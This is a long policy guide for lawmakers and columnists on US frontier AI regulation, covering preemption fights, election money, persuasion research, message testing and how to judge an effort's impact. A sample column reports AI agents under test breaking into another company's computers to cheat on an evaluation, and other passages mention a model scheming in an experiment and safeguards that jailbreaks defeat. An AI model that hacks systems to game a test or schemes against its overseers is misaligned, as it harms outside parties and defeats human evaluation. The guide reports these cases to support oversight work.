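Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Suppose Congress requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California could still demand a report within 24 hours if the national law is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. Companies want a ceiling so that they have one set of rules to follow. Many safety groups would accept a ceiling only in return for strong national rules, so preemption is the main thing that supporters of regulation have to trade in Congress.

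| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Republican budget bill | Blocked for ten years, or five in a late compromise | The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Annual defense bill | Blocked | Republicans dropped the clause |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order | Challenged in court and through federal funding | The effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026 |
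| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on developing models overridden for three years | The sponsors replaced it with FRONTIER |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Still in committee in September |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Overridden | No published text by mid-September |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE | Stronger laws stay in force | No vote by early December |

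The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Ted Cruz had rewritten the House's moratorium so that states regulating AI would risk losing broadband money. That change allowed the clause into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to protect Tennessee's laws on children and musicians, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then withdrew her support. Once the clause was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it.

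Trump asked Congress for "one Federal Standard" that November. Republicans tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill but dropped the plan, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On December 11 he signed an executive order that told White House staff to recommend a national law overriding state laws that conflicted with his policy, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so California's and New York's laws remained valid. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concludes that overriding state laws will require a deal between the parties,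 even with the whole federal government involved.

The Senate talks of September 2026 were an attempt at such a deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing rules that would require developers to design against catastrophe, let the federal government block a release, and override state laws. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test models. The negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests.

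In early December 2026 no national law overrode the states' frontier AI laws. A legislator asked to accept federal preemption of these laws can negotiate which subjects it covers, when it starts and when it ends. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, one of FRONTIER's supporters, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. A company that expects the replacements soon gives up little by accepting this condition, and it protects the public if the new federal office misses its deadlines.

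### Money and elections

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, supports candidates who favor light national rules for AI. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it reported raising $125 million in 2025. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026. Both groups kept raising money, so these early figures don't show what each spent on the elections. Carson is also president of ARI, which ran the ads in Massachusetts.

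Leading the Future made Bores its main target, and by December 2025 it was planning to spend millions of dollars against him. He lost the race for Congress by four points, which was close enough for the money to have mattered, but no one can know whether it did. One of the group's early ads also attacked him over his past job at Palantir, which supplies software to immigration authorities, so voters who turned against him may not have been thinking about AI safety.

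The other side did better in North Carolina, where a committee allied with Public First spent over $1 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary in March 2026. Neither race is good evidence of what a typical candidate should expect. A group's overall win rate would not be much better evidence, because political committees often back candidates who would win anyway, hoping they will be grateful once in Congress.

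The midterm elections of November 3 are also weak evidence of what voters think about advanced AI risk. Voters chose between candidates who disagreed about prices, immigration and the president, and few ballots offered a clear choice on frontier models. The clearest votes on AI were about data centers. Political Wire, citing CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states, reported that voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents of data centers mostly talked about electricity bills, water and pollution. A legislator can conclude that many voters will oppose AI companies over local harms, but she can't assume the same people would support a licensing law.

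What politicians did after the election may be more informative. Sixteen days later, three members of Congress published the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, praised it for leaving room for her state's own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. This is some evidence that industry money had not frightened members into silence, but these members already cared about the subject, and colleagues who decided to stay away from AI would not have announced it.

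### How bills fail, and the early signs

Most bills fail because nobody schedules them. Cruz canceled a Senate markup on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. When a chair supports a bill in interviews but won't name a date, the sponsor should ask what is ahead of it. She can then offer to shorten her bill or attach it to one the chair already wants to pass. If the committee has approved the bill but the chamber's leaders are holding it up, adding co-sponsors from their party will probably help more than another hearing.

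A coalition can also fall apart while its members still praise one another. A co-sponsor who stops sending staff to drafting meetings, or who says he is "still talking", may already have decided to leave. It is better for the sponsor to ask him privately, before publishing a new text, which change he could not accept and whether anything would make up for it.

A governor or president who plans a veto often hints at it weeks ahead, as Newsom did. A list of requested amendments is a better sign than vague worries about innovation, because someone who sends a list usually wants to be able to sign. If no list comes, the sponsor should ask the governor's staff for one while there is still time to amend the bill.

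Sometimes a bill passes but no longer does what its sponsor wanted. The usual sign is a burst of technical amendments in the final days, when few members are reading. Late changes to SB 53 removed outside audits and left many employees without whistleblower protection. To guard against this, a sponsor can start by listing the two or three clauses that the law would not be worth passing without, and give the list to her aide. The aide checks each new version of the bill against the list and tells her the same day if any of those clauses has changed.

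## Persuading the public and colleagues

A bill's sponsor and a columnist who writes about the bill both have to change minds, and persuasion experiments have measured how often that happens. In these experiments, researchers randomly choose who receives a message, then compare those people's opinions with the opinions of people who didn't. The best experiments on columns, conversations and briefings were about subjects other than AI, so they give a rough idea of how much a policymaker can achieve, but not of which arguments about AI work best.

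### What a column can change

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, gave each participant one of five published opinion pieces, or nothing, and then asked everyone about all five subjects. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on subjects such as income tax and Wall Street. One sample was 3,571 people who do small paid tasks online. The other was 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals, who saw four of the five pieces. (These are the corrected totals from *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which leaves the conclusions unchanged.)

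The researchers counted people as agreeing with an author if their answers were more favorable than the median answer in the group that read nothing, so half of that group agreed by definition. Among people who read the relevant piece, agreement was 20 percentage points higher for the online workers, at about 70 percent, and 12 points higher for the professionals. About half of the effect had faded after ten days, but the rest lasted at least a month among the online workers.

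If 100,000 people read a column to the end, and it works as well as the average piece in the online sample, about 20,000 of them will come to agree with the author, and about 10,000 will still agree a month later. A column in a newspaper with 100,000 subscribers will persuade far fewer. Coppock and colleagues guess that at most a quarter of an opinion section's readers read any one piece in it. At that rate, about 24,000 subscribers would read the column, 4,800 would come to agree with it, and 2,400 would still agree after a month.

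Even these figures may be too high. The participants had agreed to take part, while real readers skip columns that look boring or that they expect to dislike. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the online participants and employed two of the three researchers, and its scholars wrote four of the five pieces. It did let the researchers publish whatever they found. The researchers also point out that even a very successful piece reaches only about 0.2 percent of American adults. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. A columnist therefore can't expect to shift the polls, but may well persuade some of the staff and journalists who influence a particular bill.

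### What a conversation can change

Face-to-face conversations reach fewer people, and most political ones change very little. One exception is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks for someone's opinion, listens without judging it, and exchanges personal stories with them before making any argument. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported a trial with 501 voters in South Florida, which reduced prejudice against transgender people by 0.16 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and effects below 0.2 usually count as small.)

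*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) then reported three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, on unauthorized immigrants, conversations of about 11 minutes that included stories moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. The share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent. Shorter conversations with the same arguments but no stories had no detectable effect. The other two experiments, on attitudes toward transgender people, found effects of 0.08 standard deviations in person and 0.04 by telephone.

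These effects are small given the work involved, and they may not carry over to AI, where the obstacle is seldom prejudice against a group. But a legislator who wants a colleague's vote has little to lose by listening first. Before she explains her bill, she could ask him when a computer failure last caused trouble in his district and tell him what happened in hers. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) compares different kinds of storytelling, and its results favor letting people hear about the experiences of someone in another group. For an AI bill, that might mean bringing a hospital manager who has lived through a cyberattack.

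### What a briefing can change

The strongest evidence on briefing politicians comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a convention, in which 881 were chosen at random and invited to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters. About 38 percent of those invited came. A local instructor showed them a sample letter, explained what earlier trials had found and took questions. Each mayor left with a printed summary.

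The researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the comparison group, 32 percent used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, although the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 20. Since most invited mayors didn't attend, the effect per invitation was only about 4 points.

Reminder letters are cheap, few people object to them, and they bring in money. An AI bill has well-funded opponents, so a legislator should expect to persuade fewer colleagues in the same 45 minutes. The mayors' tax officials also ended up with more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that she should leave a short document that staff can pass around. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, about a quarter did not change their estimates when they learned a study's results, so she should probably move on to the next colleague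 rather than hold a third meeting with one whose view hasn't changed.

### ControlAI's method

ControlAI has briefed British parliamentarians, most of whom knew little about AI, on a much more contentious subject. Looking for members interested in AI was slow, so García Martínez also wrote to people who had never heard of her, and followed up repeatedly when they didn't answer. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her.

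She opens a briefing with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of AI companies said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and hands over the list of signatories. If she made the claim about extinction herself, the listener would expect her to prove it. If the member suspects the companies of exaggerating to attract investors, she points to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to speak out.

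Then she explains in plain words how developers train AI and why they don't fully understand the result, and gives an example of a model scheming in an experiment. She keeps the arguments short enough for a member to repeat to a constituent. At the end she asks the member to publicly support ControlAI's campaign, and asks which colleague she should meet next.

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had given public support, although people had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would accept such strong wording. The group later put the rate in Britain at about one in two. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee each, the number of lawmakers rose from about 50 to over 100 in two months.

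This is an impressive record for fewer than 15 people, but it is not a controlled result like the one from Brazil. Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with mayors they did not invite. ControlAI's rate covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, and some of them may have been ready to sign before it began. The organization also chooses what to count and uses the totals to raise money. A lawmaker also risks little by signing. García Martínez herself warns that parliamentarians are too polite to say a meeting was useless, and looks for actions such as offering an introduction or sponsoring an event. A vote against one's own party would be stronger evidence than a signature or either of these actions.

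A policymaker can copy the method without accepting the success rate. It takes little effort, and a member of parliament has an advantage over campaigners because her colleagues already answer her messages.

### Whether to lead with extinction

ControlAI leads with the risk of extinction. Other campaigners think this is a mistake with the general public, and they have some evidence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. People saw four messages at a time and picked the one that would most move them to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall.

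They suggest several explanations, including that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to care about a danger nobody has experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. It measured which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed their minds or led them to act. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

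A British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, and over a quarter of them later signed a real petition for regulation. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100 and extinction scored 14. Jobs scored only 58, so the best subject in one country may be mediocre in another. Testing messages is affordable. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, budgeted about $13,000 to recruit participants for message experiments in Britain and the United States.

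Warnings that AI could cause human extinction don't seem to distract people from its present harms, despite the common complaint that they do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout.

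*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that the complaint is false. That slightly overstates the evidence. In one of the three experiments, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, and only the next experiment failed to repeat that result. Hoes and Gilardi also studied the public's concern, not how governments divide their money and time.

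A long and direct case for extinction risk may persuade people better than a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or something close to it. But people who attend such an event are not typical of the public, and the survey had no comparison group.

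The two sides are largely describing different audiences. The evidence favors emphasizing nearer harms in a mass petition, while ControlAI's experience suggests that a lawmaker with 45 minutes to ask questions will listen to a case about extinction. The best message also depends on what the speaker wants people to do. Trippenbach and colleagues expect public anger about everyday harms to create demand for wider safeguards, but nobody has shown that it does, and voters who are angry about jobs may get only a law about jobs.

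It is safest to choose a harm that the proposed law would reduce. Someone who wants DNA screening can talk about an engineered virus, and someone who wants incident reports can talk about the attack on Hugging Face. Severe risks can also be described concretely. In the study behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was an invented one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. A politician who uses an invented story should say so. One who believes that extinction is possible should also admit it when asked, because an audience that finds out later will wonder what else she left out.

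### Concern when asked, and priority when not

Polls on AI seem to contradict one another, mostly because their questions differ. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited by Our World in Data, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Respondents in both polls were asked about AI rather than bringing it up themselves, and it takes no effort to say that one is concerned.

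The answers are very different when people have to think of AI on their own. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9 percent mentioned AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear and similar weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Both surveys predate the incidents and resignations of 2026, so more people may now mention AI without prompting.

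Small changes in a poll's wording also affect its results. *Effective AI Outreach* cites an older American survey in which 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. In a similar YouGov poll, 44 percent called it very or somewhat likely. Yet in the first survey, 72 percent said they worried about AI little or not at all in everyday life.

A legislator can use the first kind of poll to reassure a colleague that supporting a bill won't offend voters. For example, ControlAI's YouGov poll found that 87 percent of the British public would require developers to prove their systems safe before release. She shouldn't use it to promise that voters will reward him for supporting the bill, because few people choose a candidate on an issue they wouldn't have raised themselves. Before she quotes any figure, her aide should find the full question, the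 answer choices and who paid for the poll.

### How an issue becomes partisan

The speaker's party can matter more than the argument. Political scientists call information about which party supports a policy a party cue. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare policy and told some of them which party supposedly backed it. Those students largely followed their own party, even against their usual views, and most denied that this had influenced them.

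People can also reject a view because the other party's politicians hold it. In *Party Cues in the News*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage of climate change and concluded that Republican voters had become more skeptical partly because they heard Democratic politicians talk about it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since other things were happening over the same years, but it suggests that a famous politician who leads on AI could make the other party's voters more skeptical of the risks.

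The op-ed experiments are more encouraging. In the online sample, the libertarian pieces moved Republicans by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.58, so an argument from the other side still worked fairly well. The gap between the parties was clearest for the piece on a flat tax. That may be because it was written by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican and the only politician among the op-ed writers, or because Republicans liked the policy more.

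AI is not yet a partisan issue. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. In Britain, *UK AI Compass* reports that the voters leaving Labour are the most worried about AI, and that some are moving right to Reform and others left to the Greens. A speaker who attacks the president and calls for AI incident reporting in the same speech risks making the issue partisan. Most people will learn of the speech only from a news item that begins with the speaker's name and party.

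A well-known partisan can reduce the danger by appearing with someone from the other party, or by letting that person speak first. If nobody will join her, she may do more good by persuading members of her own party in private. She should also avoid insulting the people she wants to win over. Kalla and Broockman recall that when Hillary Clinton called many of Donald Trump's supporters "deplorables" in 2016, his campaign repeated the remark in its advertisements.

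### A passage for a column

Suppose a columnist at a California newspaper wants readers to support a broader duty to report incidents. He has room for about 150 words:

> In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers to look for clues that would help them cheat on the test. Staff had noticed warning signs in May, but the tests continued. Nobody was hurt, and the company shut the agents down. Experts disagree about whether we could still stop a much more capable system. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton warns that AI could wipe out humanity, while other scientists think it will never be able to. I don't know who is right, but either way we should hear about the next incident within days. California law did not require OpenAI to report this one, largely because nobody was injured. Please ask your state senator whether they will vote to make AI companies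 report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt.

| Sentence | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| 1. The attack | Readers can check a real event, and will remember it more easily than a forecast |
| 2. The agents' purpose | Many people assume that a dangerous AI must be conscious or evil, and this one only wanted a better score |
| 3. The signs in May | It shows a human failure that a law could help to correct |
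| 4. Nobody was hurt | A critic would say so anyway, and the writer is more believable if he says it first |
| 5. Experts disagree | It moves from the attack to the larger risk without claiming that one proves the other |
| 6. Hinton and his critics | It gives the worst case from a named scientist, and tells readers that others reject it |
| 7. "I don't know who is right" | A reader who doubts the worst case can still agree with the request |
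| 8. The gap in the law | It explains why the request is necessary |
| 9. The question | It names one person who can act, and the answer is yes or no |

The sixth sentence relies on readers respecting scientists, which seems a safe assumption in Britain at least. In its 2025/26 public engagement survey, DSIT, the science ministry, found that 73 percent of adults wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. The passage doesn't mention political parties, so supporters of either one can send the question. For a private briefing, the legislator could keep the first eight sentences almost unchanged and replace the last with a request to co-sponsor the bill. For readers in other countries, the columnist would have to check what the law there requires and change the last two sentences.

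## Judging whether the effort helped or did harm

Suppose the columnist's passage persuades 2,000 readers to write to their state senators. He can count the letters, but nobody is safer until the law changes, and the senators might have changed it without any letters. A legislator who counts her meetings and speeches has the same problem. 80,000 Hours tells people entering government to expect real uncertainty about whether a policy they helped pass did any good.

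Effort is a poor guide to results because similar campaigns can end very differently. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt of the Roosevelt Institute compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions. Both had taken more than a decade and a great deal of money. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck.

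### What to count

It is better to count decisions that other people made and that an outsider can check.

| Result | Evidence for it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A changed clause | The two versions of the bill, side by side | The sponsor had already agreed to the change |
| A funded post | The budget line and the name of the person hired | The office gave an existing employee a new title |
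| A published test result | The report, and what the company did next | The company chose an easy test |
| A new company practice | Staff who can explain why it began | The company wanted it for business reasons |

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, may have made the company's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, says he believes it did. The work needed many busy departments to cooperate on a goal that businesses don't usually pursue, so he doubts it would have happened without the policy.

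That is a sensible argument, though it comes from someone responsible for the policy. A critic replied that about ten hours of effort would still defeat the safeguards on almost any model, which is a small delay for someone building a weapon. If the critic is right, the company changed its practice but the risk hardly fell.

An aide should check results more than once. Teles and Schmitt point out that the Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous but was gradually undone, while airline deregulation lasted. A year after a new clause takes effect, and again two years later, the aide could find out whether it is still in force and whether anyone has used it.

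### What would have happened anyway

Before she starts, the legislator should estimate how likely the change is if she does nothing, because afterwards any success will look like her own work. She and her aide can each write down an estimate.

*Lobbying and Policy Change*, a study of 98 issues in Washington, found that 60 percent of recent lobbying campaigns had not changed policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. A research review, *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* (2020), reports that scholars who look for an effect of advocacy on policy are usually disappointed, probably in part because of how they measure it.

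The policymaker can sometimes test whether her effort worked. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) recommends control groups for narrow questions about tactics. Suppose she wants to brief 40 undecided colleagues but has time for only 20, so her aide picks 20 names at random. Two months later, seven of the colleagues she briefed have co-sponsored her bill, as have four of those she didn't brief. Her briefings probably won about three co-sponsors rather than seven, though with such small groups the difference could be luck.

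*The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four experiments like this, with three professional lobbyists in two state legislatures, and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. The Brazilian mayors were easier to influence. A legislator may have more influence on her colleagues than a lobbyist would, but she shouldn't assume that she does.

A random draw can't show who changed one particular clause, but contribution analysis can help. The European Evaluation Society's *Advocacy evaluation* (2022) favors this method when nobody can prove cause and effect. The aide writes down each step that should have happened if the legislator's note worked: a colleague read it, raised it with the sponsor, and the sponsor's staff redrafted the clause. Then the aide looks for evidence of each step and for other explanations. If the new wording appeared in a trade group's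 letter a month before the note, the note probably wasn't the cause. The aide should also ask someone who opposed the change, since opponents have little reason to exaggerate the note's effect.

### An estimate with invented numbers

Suppose a bill has a 10 percent chance of passing, and the legislator's work would raise that to 12 percent. Suppose also that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, and that passing the bill would cut it to 9.5 percent. Her work makes that half-point reduction 2 percentage points more likely, so it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

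But the bill might backfire. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that it would raise the risk by half a point instead of lowering it by the same amount. On average, it would then lower the risk by one sixth of a point (two thirds of half a point minus one third of half a point). Multiplying that by 0.02 gives about 1 in 30,000. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, that is equivalent to saving about 330 lives, which is a very good result for a few hours of work a week.

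All of these inputs are guesses. The bill's chance of passing is the easiest to estimate, because she can look at what happened to similar bills. The size of the risk is much harder to estimate, and even a specialist like Greenblatt has revised one of his estimates considerably. The table starts from the result of 1 in 30,000 and changes one guess at a time.

| Changed guess | Expected reduction in risk |
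|---|---|
| Her work adds 0.2 points to the bill's chances, not 2 | 1 in 300,000 |
| The risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, not 10 | 1 in 300,000 |
| The bill would change the risk by a tenth, not a twentieth | 1 in 15,000 |
| The chance of backfiring is one in two | None |
| The chance of backfiring is two in three | The risk rises by 1 in 30,000 |

If her first three guesses are wrong, her work will do more or less good than she expected, but underestimating the chance of backfiring could mean it does harm. She should therefore spend some of her time improving the bill instead of promoting it.

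Suppose she leaves the bill's chance of passing at 10 percent but gets an amendment that halves its chance of backfiring, from one in three to one in six. The bill's average effect doubles, from one sixth of a percentage point to one third. Multiplying the gain of one sixth of a point by the 10 percent chance of passing gives 1 in 6,000. That is five times the gain from promoting the original text. An amendment to a bill that is likely to pass would be worth more.

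She should also subtract the bill's ordinary costs, such as delays to useful products.

### How an effort can do harm

80,000 Hours advises people to first rule out any action that might do great harm. Besides turning AI into a partisan issue, an effort can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Harm | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A bad rule that lasts | New incidents fall outside the rule, while safety staff spend most of their time complying with it | Set a date for reviewing the rule, and let the regulator replace requirements that don't work |
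| False comfort | Ministers cite the law as a reason to do nothing more | Publish a list of what the law doesn't cover, starting with the last serious incident |
| A race between countries | Colleagues quote her warnings to argue for faster development | Whenever she says how powerful AI may become, add the evidence that developers can't reliably control it |
| Too much power for a government or a few firms | An exemption fits only one company, or an agency punishes a critic | Require written reasons, a right of appeal and reports to the legislature |
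| Lost trust | Opponents keep quoting an old prediction | Give odds and a date in advance, and admit mistakes before others point them out |

A rule can become a bad one because the threat changes. In 2016 and 2018 Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic that dealt mainly with prescriptions. According to 80,000 Hours, deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own policy, which it can revise much faster than a legislature can revise a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei writes that a fixed list of safety requirements can leave out some of the biggest risks while requirements that matter very little take up 95 percent of the compliance effort.

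An effort can do harm by giving people false comfort that a problem is being handled, and this is hard to notice because everyone involved is pleased. Teles and Schmitt observe that a small law often convinces politicians that they have dealt with a problem and leaves campaigners too exhausted to ask for more. Voluntary monitoring can also create false comfort. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to comparing METR's work at Anthropic with bank supervision, because bank supervision works only when the government can impose serious penalties.

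Warnings about AI's power can also encourage a race, a danger Karnofsky described in his 2023 essay *How major governments can help with the most important century*. Some people mainly fear that another country will develop powerful AI before theirs does, while others fear that AI could endanger everyone. He expected governments to pay too much attention to the first fear. One of his remedies was better intelligence on other countries' AI, which could show that a rival is close to building powerful AI or prevent a race against one that isn't.

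Rules can also strengthen whoever proposed them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The rules may still be good, but a sponsor should check whose position they would protect. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He suggests that anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

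People trust a speaker less after a failed prediction, and the speaker may need that trust later. Karnofsky describes a long "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if one company alone stopped development at that point, most people would see it as crying wolf.

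Broken promises also damage trust. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 revision of the policy dropped a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. The critic who doubted the jailbreak safeguards recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The policy had always allowed revisions, and Karnofsky wants people to judge the changes on their merits. But a politician who had cited the old commitment as a reason not to legislate would now look foolish.

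### Whether governments should wait

In the 2023 essay, Karnofsky was nervous about most ways governments might regulate AI. He thought people still knew very little about what the most important situations would look like. He also called governments "stickier" than companies, meaning they find it harder to drop rules that no longer make sense. He preferred that governments keep their options open by hiring people who understood the risks, paying for alignment research and helping AI companies protect themselves from theft. In a footnote he added that even a very influential person can hardly predict what a government will end up doing.

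Later events only partly support him. The European Union postponed some of its AI rules in 2026, and California legislators introduced bills to strengthen SB 53 about 14 months after Newsom signed it. Governments can therefore correct AI laws, but more slowly than the technology changes.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the stricter view that the law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves. The usual reply is that waiting has drawbacks too. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, agree with Karnofsky that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now, but stress that building a competent regulator takes a long time. If governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". They would begin now with reporting duties, whistleblower protection and expert staff. Bullock (2026) admits that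 to a libertarian this looks like giving the government a tool and trusting it not to invent reasons to use it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which a reader of his article argued makes it much harder to build up expert staff.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Zvi supported them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, arguing that without this groundwork governments would either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

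In 2025 Amodei supported only transparency laws, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. By June 2026 he thought the time for waiting had passed, and he wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models.

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. But he was also disappointed by how little interest there was in regulation strong enough to keep the risks low, and he agreed that governments can't leave the problem to the companies. If political will grew sharply, he would support something like drug approval, in which each developer has to make the case that its risks are low. He works for a company that such rules would bind, which is a reason to give his preference for flexibility slightly less weight.

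He also noticed that governments find it much easier to require what AI companies already do. A legislator could therefore ask one company to adopt a good practice and then propose requiring it of all of them. She would have plenty to choose from, since 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists 39 projects he would like to see, some of them non-technical.

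Whether to delay the invented bill depends on how much the delay would improve it, how much of the danger falls in the meantime, and whether the bill could still pass later. Suppose a year's delay would let legislators halve the chance of backfiring, from one in three to one in six, and so double the bill's average benefit. If a fifth of the danger falls in that year, the delayed bill does 1.6 times as much good as it would if passed now, because it has twice the effect on the remaining four fifths. If more than half of the danger falls in that year, it is better to pass the bill now. Waiting looks worse if the public would lose interest by next year, making the bill less likely to pass. A simple duty to report incidents is unlikely to backfire, so a legislator has little to gain by delaying it.
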